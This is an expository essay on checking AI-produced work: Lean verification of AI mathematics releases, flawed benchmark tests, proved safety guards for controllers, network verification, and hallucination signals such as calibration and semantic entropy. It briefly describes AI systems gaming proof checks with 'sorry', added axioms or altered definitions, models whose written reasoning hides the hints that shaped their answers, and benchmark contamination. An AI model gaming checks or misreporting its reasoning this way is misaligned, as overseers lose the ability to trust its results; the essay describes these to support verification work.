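The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how convincing a proof sounds or who wrote it, so a network can submit any number of wrong proofs without getting one accepted. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested this approach on open problems. They argue that language models are increasingly good at mathematics but too unreliable to trust by themselves, so the models should write their proofs in a language like Lean.

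A Lean file that compiles is not always a proof of the intended theorem. If the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, Lean issues a warning but still processes the file. An AI system could also assume the conclusion as an axiom, or change a definition to make the theorem easy. In the blog post *Updates* (2026), gasstationmanager recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and comparing the finished proofs with them, using the tools SafeVerify and Comparator. Lean's own public leaderboard for formal proofs also uses Comparator to verify submissions automatically.

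Translating an argument into Lean takes time, though it can take less time than finding the argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. People may need much longer to follow such a proof. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that the mathematician Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found.

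### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the document runs to 249 pages. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, although a model had produced the arguments.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, and this time many had no Lean proof. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and collected the results it judged significant in 722 manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family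 can contain a main result along with its consequences and alternative proofs.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to add more formalisations.

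OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a claim. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit at OpenAI found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found it.

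The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because one day is far too short to read 722 manuscripts. Bañuelos reports that 719 of the 722 were still online at the end of October. This could mean they contain few fatal errors or that few people have read them closely.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts are cautious. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

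Poor writing slows the review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same mathematician asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one prominent result as a "serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, because that answer needs checking too.

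Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These failures matter most for the results without a Lean proof. Suppose a model writes correct proofs for 400 of 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the other 3,600. Reviewers who accept every correct proof and overlook the error in 5% of the wrong ones will accept 580 proofs, of which 180, or 31%, are wrong. If the model had tried 800 problems and got 400 right, the same reviewers would accept 420 proofs, of which only 20 would be wrong. With Lean, the number of failed attempts doesn't matter, because the kernel rejects every invalid proof.

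A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but not how the result was produced. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. Sutherland considers this claim unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### Whether the formal statement matches the question

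The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some natural number n below 5 (such as 3) satisfies n − 5 = 0, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A theorem can also be empty, as when it begins "for every even prime greater than 2". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows.

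A dispute over a larger result raises the same issue. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page argument private while they examined it. After the committee released the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the theorem falls short of the prize problem because it proves only "weak existence". Such proofs show that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing the limit's properties, and the official description of the problem excludes them.

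The author is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but readers can assess this objection by comparing the formal theorem with the official description. Checking by the kernel can't resolve it. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mostly confirm that the Lean code agrees with OpenAI's written claims. That check is necessary, but it doesn't establish that the claims answer the prize question.

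Even if the formal statement is right and its formal proof is valid, the accompanying written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

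Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

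How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to use. Someone who needs only the main theorem can compare its formal statement with the question and ignore the paper, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in new work gets no assurance from Lean. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Experts can still compare a particular statement with its translation, since the result is about all possible texts.

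### Tests of computer programs

Programmers more often rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Tests are weaker than proofs because they leave other inputs untried. For example, a program that computes "or" instead of exclusive-or will pass if the tests omit the case where both inputs are 1.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that rejects negative ages, and the test requires the exact error message "age must be positive". A function that rejects them with the message "invalid age" does what the programmer asked but fails the test.

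OpenAI found this fault in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which language models fix problems in real software and hidden tests check the fixes. In an audit published in February 2026, it examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, and again found tests that reject correct solutions.

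So when a program fails a test, both the program and the test need checking. Faulty tests also affect measurements of progress. If the tests for 16% of a benchmark's problems reject good answers, a model that scores well above 84% must have matched details that the problem descriptions didn't specify, perhaps because it had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems.

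### Guards on a learned controller

When a network controls a machine, a guard can check each proposed action before the machine carries it out. The guard compares the action with a rule that people have proved safe. If the action breaks the rule, the guard replaces it with a safe one, such as braking. This provides a stronger guarantee than only running the system and recording what happens, which Platzer points out can give statistical guarantees at most.

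Take a car that travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The controller makes one decision per second, and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². If it accelerates for one second, it covers 20 + ½ · 2 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. To stop from that speed it needs 22² / (2 · 5) = 48.4 m. Accelerating is therefore safe only if at least 21 + 48.4 = 69.4 m are free. For speed v, acceleration a, braking b and time t between decisions, the rule is

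free distance ≥ v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b)

Holding a speed of 20 m/s for one second takes 20 m, and stopping then takes another 40 m, for a total of 60 m. Braking at once requires 40 m.

| Free distance | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | safe | safe | safe |
| 65 m | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 50 m | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 35 m | unsafe | unsafe | too late to stop |

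The guard prevents the situation in the last row, provided the car starts with enough room to stop. If the guard allows the car to accelerate, at least 48.4 m remain after one second, which is the distance the car needs to stop at its new speed. If the car brakes with only 40 m free, it covers 17.5 m in the first second and slows to 15 m/s. It then has 22.5 m left and needs 15² / 10 = 22.5 m to stop. Each decision leaves the car enough room to stop, so it never hits the obstacle, whatever the network outputs.

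The proof assumes that the brakes work as described. On a wet road they might slow the car at only 3 m/s². If the guard allowed the car to accelerate with 69.4 m free, it would reach 22 m/s with 48.4 m left and hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

Stefan Mitsch and Platzer developed a method called ModelPlex that addresses this problem by deriving two kinds of check from a proved model of the machine. One compares the controller's decisions with the model, and the other compares the machine's observed motion with the model. A car that slows at 3 m/s² would fail the second check the first time it braked. The warning is useful if that first braking is gentle, but it comes too late if it is the emergency stop.

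In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer used such checks while a controller was still learning. As long as the observed motion fits the model, the learner can choose only actions that the proof permits. When the motion departs from the model, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try other actions, including some that return the system to conditions the model covers.

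A guard is easier to get right than a full controller because it enforces only one requirement. But an action can meet that requirement and still be a bad one. For example, a car that stays parked when it should be driving satisfies the braking rule.

### Proving a bound for a range of inputs

Before anyone uses a network, researchers can also try to prove that its output stays within certain bounds for every input in a range. For example, suppose both inputs to the first exclusive-or network, y = h1 − 2·h2, lie between 0.9 and 1, and any output above 0.25 counts as "true". We want to prove that the output always counts as "false".

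The quickest method is to calculate a range for each unit in turn. The sum of the inputs lies between 1.8 and 2, so h1 lies between 1.8 and 2 and h2 between 0.8 and 1. The output is therefore at least 1.8 − 2·1 = −0.2 and at most 2 − 2·0.8 = 0.4. These bounds are valid, but they don't prove the claim, because 0.4 is above 0.25.

The method doesn't account for the dependence of h1 and h2 on the same inputs, which means h1 can't be at its highest while h2 is at its lowest. Both units are active throughout this range, so the output is (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − (x1 + x2). This lies between 0 and 0.2, so the network's answer is always "false".

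This exact calculation was easy because neither ReLU switched on or off within the range. In general, a verifier may have to consider each unit both on and off. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, such combinations. Good verifiers rule out many of them at once, but Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is easy to confirm that a given input causes a violation, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case.

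Their proof shows that ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. When u and v are 0 or 1, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v) computes "or", and 1 − u computes "not". We can build a network that calculates several "or" conditions and adds up the results. The total equals the number of conditions only if all are true. If extra units rule out fractional inputs, a method that quickly determined whether any given network could reach a given output would also quickly solve every satisfiability problem.

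Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some NP-complete problems must take to solve. Even if the disproof is correct, it doesn't imply that a fast method for solving them exists.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, has since included questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Difficulty depends on the question as well as the network's size, and a question about changes to a few pixels can be much easier than one about changes to all of them. VGG-16 is still thousands of times smaller than a language model with a trillion weights.

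The bounds are useful only if someone can state what the output should be for every input in a range. This is possible for a car. A researcher could try to prove that the network never accelerates when the car is moving at 20 m/s with less than 69.4 m free. Platzer's survey includes work that combines such proofs about a network with proofs about the machine it controls. For a photograph, the usual claim is only that small changes to the pixels don't change the label. Platzer's rain classifier, which detects darkness, might pass this test on every photograph of a dry night and still label them all "raining".

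### When the network misreads the input

Guards and proofs about a machine depend on correct inputs. If a camera and a neural network estimate the free distance at 80 m when it is 50 m, the braking rule allows the car to accelerate. One second later, the car has 29 m left and needs 48.4 m to stop.

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) studies this problem in systems where a network turns raw data into symbols and a symbolic program computes with them. In the main example, the network reads two handwritten digits and the program adds them. If the digits are 3 and 5 but the network reads 4 and 4, the program still returns the correct sum, 8. Checking the addition reveals no error, and neither does comparing the result with the true sum. Bembenek and Murray call the system "output correct" on this input but not "symbol correct",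 because its symbols don't match the handwritten digits.

The misreading matters when someone uses the symbols for anything else. If an engineer replaces the addition with a subtraction, the system returns 4 − 4 = 0 instead of 3 − 5 = −2. Proofs about the program also apply only to the digits the network outputs. For example, the sum of two digits is provably at least as large as either digit. But if the network reads 9 and 1 as 2 and 3, the system returns 5, which is less than the 9 on the page.

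Bembenek and Murray prove that, for some programs, such as exclusive-or, no amount of training on correct outputs can guarantee that a network reads the symbols correctly. A network that reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the right output in all four cases, because flipping both inputs doesn't change whether exactly one of them is 1.

Addition gives a network less room for such mistakes. If it read every 3 as a 4, it would return 8 for two 3s instead of 6, so testing it on pairs of equal digits would expose the error. These tests can't rule out a mistake on a particular pair of images, such as an untidy 3 and an untidy 5 that both look like a 4. Nine of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 8, so only someone who looks at the page can tell which pair is there.

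## Estimating whether an answer is right when nothing can check it

For most factual, medical and legal questions, no checker can settle the answer when someone needs it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts how lawyers had to pay $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented court cases they had believed were real. The lawyers could have looked those cases up, but a doctor can't look up which of two diagnoses fits a particular patient.

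Researchers call plausible, confidently stated falsehoods like these hallucinations. Someone who can't check an answer can still estimate how likely it is to be right from the model's probabilities, its stated confidence, or how much its answers vary. If the estimate is low, the model can abstain, which means answering "I don't know".

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

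Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points, so the model is overconfident. If it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 55 are right, the gap is 5 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is 10 points.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average even when it is badly wrong about one kind of question. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers about drugs, all at 90% confidence.

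| Questions | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| common drugs | 80 | 78 (97.5%) | 7.5 points too low |
| rare drugs | 20 | 12 (60%) | 30 points too high |
| all | 100 | 90 (90%) | none |

A doctor who asks about a rare drug should expect 60% accuracy, not 90%. Splitting the questions further, for instance into rare drugs for children and for adults, might reveal other differences, but each group would soon have too few answers to estimate its accuracy. No split gives the probability that a single answer is right, since that answer is either right or wrong. The 90% describes a group of answers, and each answer belongs to many groups.

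Calibrated confidence can also be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 75% for every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to doubt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to state calibrated confidence. In two of three training runs, the model learned to state 29% for practically every answer, which reduced its overconfidence but made its stated confidence almost useless for judging individual answers.

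### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, since the model calculates it anyway. On multiple-choice questions, these probabilities can be well calibrated after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward.

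Moon found a similar change in four families of open models. Training on preferences between answers raised the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. Dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature, can correct much of this overconfidence. If two options have logits of 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 82%. The first option is still ahead, so the correction makes the model less confident without changing its answer.

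Token probabilities are harder to use when the model can word the same answer in different ways. A model might put all its probability on sentences that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide it evenly among ten wordings. Each sentence then has a probability of only 10%, although the total probability of answering Paris is 100%.

A user can ask the model how confident it is, which takes only one more question. The models in Moon's main tests nearly always stated confidence close to 100%. Another method, called P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply instead of a stated percentage. In Moon's tests, when an answer needed a 75% chance of being right to be worthwhile, using raw P(True) to decide when to answer was worse than never answering.

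P(True) worked better after Moon recalibrated it using questions with known answers. When the models answered only if the recalibrated P(True) exceeded 50%, they answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When they had to answer every question, they got 35 to 61% right, depending on the model. However, the recalibration questions came from the same collection as the test questions, and a user with a new kind of question could not arrange that.

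### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

We can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

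Semantic entropy compares the meanings of the answers rather than their exact words, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a general test for unreliable answers.

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
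2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller specialised program judges this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers are in one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the formula for semantic entropy as SE = −Σ p(c)·log p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the share of samples in group c can replace p(c).

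Suppose we ask how long a tenant has to appeal against an eviction order and get these ten answers.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p·ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | "30 days", "Thirty days", "Within 30 days", "The tenant has 30 days", "You have thirty days", "It is 30 days" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 14 days | "14 days", "Two weeks", "Within fourteen days" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 60 days | "60 days" | 0.1 | 0.23 |

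The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. If we treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. That figure would still be 2.30 if all ten sentences meant 30 days, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

The result depends on how strictly the program groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

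Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a probe of the models' activations 0.687.

They also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4. Biographies of the same person can differ because the model mentions different facts each time, even when it is sure of them. So they split each biography into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

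Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595 in *BEACON* (2026), much lower than the 0.790 from 2024. BEACON combines it with 30 other measurements and reached 0.825 in its best run. The comparison favours BEACON because it uses the developers' own benchmark and their best result. Still, the low score for semantic entropy shows that the 2024 result may not carry over to other questions and models.

### Errors that the model repeats

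If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so the method would miss the error if Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used for sampling. They give the example of a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a different one. They did not design the method to detect misconceptions learned from the training data.

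We don't know what share of errors are arbitrary rather than consistent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors must be common, because semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than methods that could also detect consistent errors. This is plausible for the models they tested, but the other methods might have been poor at detecting both kinds. Newer models may also have a different mix of errors.

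Rewording the question can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur in every wording. Rewording can't expose the recurring errors, which the paper calls "confabulations", nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the term.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that even high entropy doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge it needs or fails to use knowledge it has. Searching reliable sources would help in the first case but might not in the second.

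Consistent errors are a particular concern in medicine. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate, since answers are more trustworthy when the samples agree. But a model trained on many texts that recommend an outdated dose might recommend that dose every time. There is little evidence on how well such a gate would work. Only five of the 21 sources in the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies or evaluations of models. The sources differed too much, even in how they defined hallucination, for the reviewers to combine their results.

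### Asking other models

A second model may not share the first one's misconceptions. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4%, and they give the same wrong answer even less often. If they always make the same mistakes, they are both wrong on 20%, and their agreement adds no evidence.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The three gave different expansions, all wrong, so a user who compared them would have had reason to doubt them. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two models from other companies did similarly badly, so a user who checked with another model could have got the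 same wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that language models share this weakness because they receive words as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than one letter at a time. Models that learn from similar text in similar ways are likely to share other weaknesses too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who found the answer in separate sources.

### Written reasoning

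Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation and gives the user more to read. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, reliably counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling out the word and considering each letter in turn. A reader can check these steps against the word without knowing what happened inside the network.

The steps are less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but the model's attribution graph showed a different method. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

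An explanation that misstates how the model reached its answer does no harm when every step can be checked, as with a sum. It is more dangerous when the answer rests on judgement. If a model recommends a diagnosis because the question hinted at it, but cites a list of symptoms as its reason, a doctor may mistake the answer for independent confirmation of the hint. For a bare fact, such as a date of birth, there may be no steps to check.

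### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these numerical signals into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Suppose a model gives a probability to each of four diagnoses, and a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly.

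We then sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 for the four diagnoses, the set contains the first two. The method guarantees that such sets include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

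The guarantee requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model's sets will often contain most of the diagnoses.

With n known cases and α as the share of errors we will accept, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

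The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If four-fifths of patients have common diseases, sets meet the guarantee by including the true diagnosis for 97.5% of those patients and 60% of patients with rare diseases. A hospital can calibrate separately for groups it can identify in advance, but it needs enough cases with known diagnoses in each group. Sets with one diagnosis can also be wrong more than 10% of the time, if larger sets are wrong rarely enough to keep the average at 90%.

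The 90% is also an average over the choice of past patients. With 99 past patients, the actual coverage of a given threshold typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

Exchangeability often fails in practice. Patients at another hospital may have different diseases, and doctors may consult the model only about difficult cases. Free text causes another difficulty because there is no complete list of possible answers. If the set is limited to answers the model has sampled, it can't include a right answer that the model never produces.

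### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that two stages of training encourage hallucination. The first is learning to predict text. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 365 dates. These probabilities are calibrated, since each date is right about one time in 365, but any date the model outputs will almost certainly be wrong.

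They formalise this by comparing generating an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Half the answers to judge are valid and half are random errors, and an answer counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

error rate of answers ≥ 2 × (error rate of judgements) − V/E − δ

where V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday, there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If a calibrated model judges 10% of answers incorrectly, it must therefore give wrong answers at least 2 × 10% − 0.5% = 19.5% of the time.

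For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

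Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

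One proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1 point, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and an answer with a 75% chance of being right scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average.

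In the example of the tenant's deadline, which method looks best depends on the penalty. Suppose 30 days is correct, and the model gives each answer as often as it did in the ten samples. One method always answers. The other method draws two answers and abstains unless they agree, so it is right 36% of the time and wrong 10%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Always answer | Answer only if two samples agree | Always abstain |
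|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 9 | −3.00 | −0.54 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the more cautious method looks worse, although it cuts wrong answers from 40% to 10%. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a similar method on SimpleQA with four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so it lowered accuracy. When they stated the penalties, the method improved all four models' scores. With no penalty, they used a version that picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

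Without the extra step, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough to bring their scores up to zero.

The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, a later model, had 57% accuracy and a much-quoted 86% "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If the rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, the model was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined to answer about 6%. The 86% can't be the share of all its answers that were wrong, because it answered 57% of the questions correctly.

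### Objections to the argument about scoring

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives scoring a smaller role. It argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring amplifies it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a language model. The two positions are compatible if the claim about limits applies only to models that must attempt an answer.

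It is also uncertain how much changing the benchmarks would help. The experiment with four models shows that penalties favour a more cautious method, but it doesn't show that companies would respond by building more cautious models. There is some evidence that rewards can change a model's behaviour directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

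Moon's results are a more serious problem for the proposal, because the stated threshold hardly affected the models' behavior. The main tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 versions from different stages of training. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained, with two larger models for comparison.

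| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 50%, with added line | Threshold 90%, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

If a model followed the rule, raising the threshold would never make it abstain less, unless the threshold itself changed the model's confidence. Without the added line, the 12 versions abstained less on average when the threshold rose. The added line affected abstention far more than the threshold did, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

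With the line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. A model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would also abstain at about the same rate for every threshold. But Moon found that abstention changed little across thresholds even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct, so poor estimates of that probability can't be the whole explanation. Moon tested fairly small models, and the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the penalty.

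Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered about 1% of questions. Adding the harmless instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." raised that share to at least 93%, because the model had learned to abstain after one form of prompt.

### The rain classifier

Distribution shift occurs when a system receives inputs that differ from its training data. Suppose Platzer's rain classifier, which learned to detect darkness instead of rain, could also answer questions about pictures. If it received a photograph of a rainy afternoon, every signal in this section could support the wrong answer.

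| Signal | Possible result for the rainy afternoon |
|---|---|
| probability of the answer | 99% for "not raining", because the picture is bright |
| stated confidence | also 99%, if the system reports that probability |
| repeated answers | "not raining" ten times out of ten, so the entropy is 0 |
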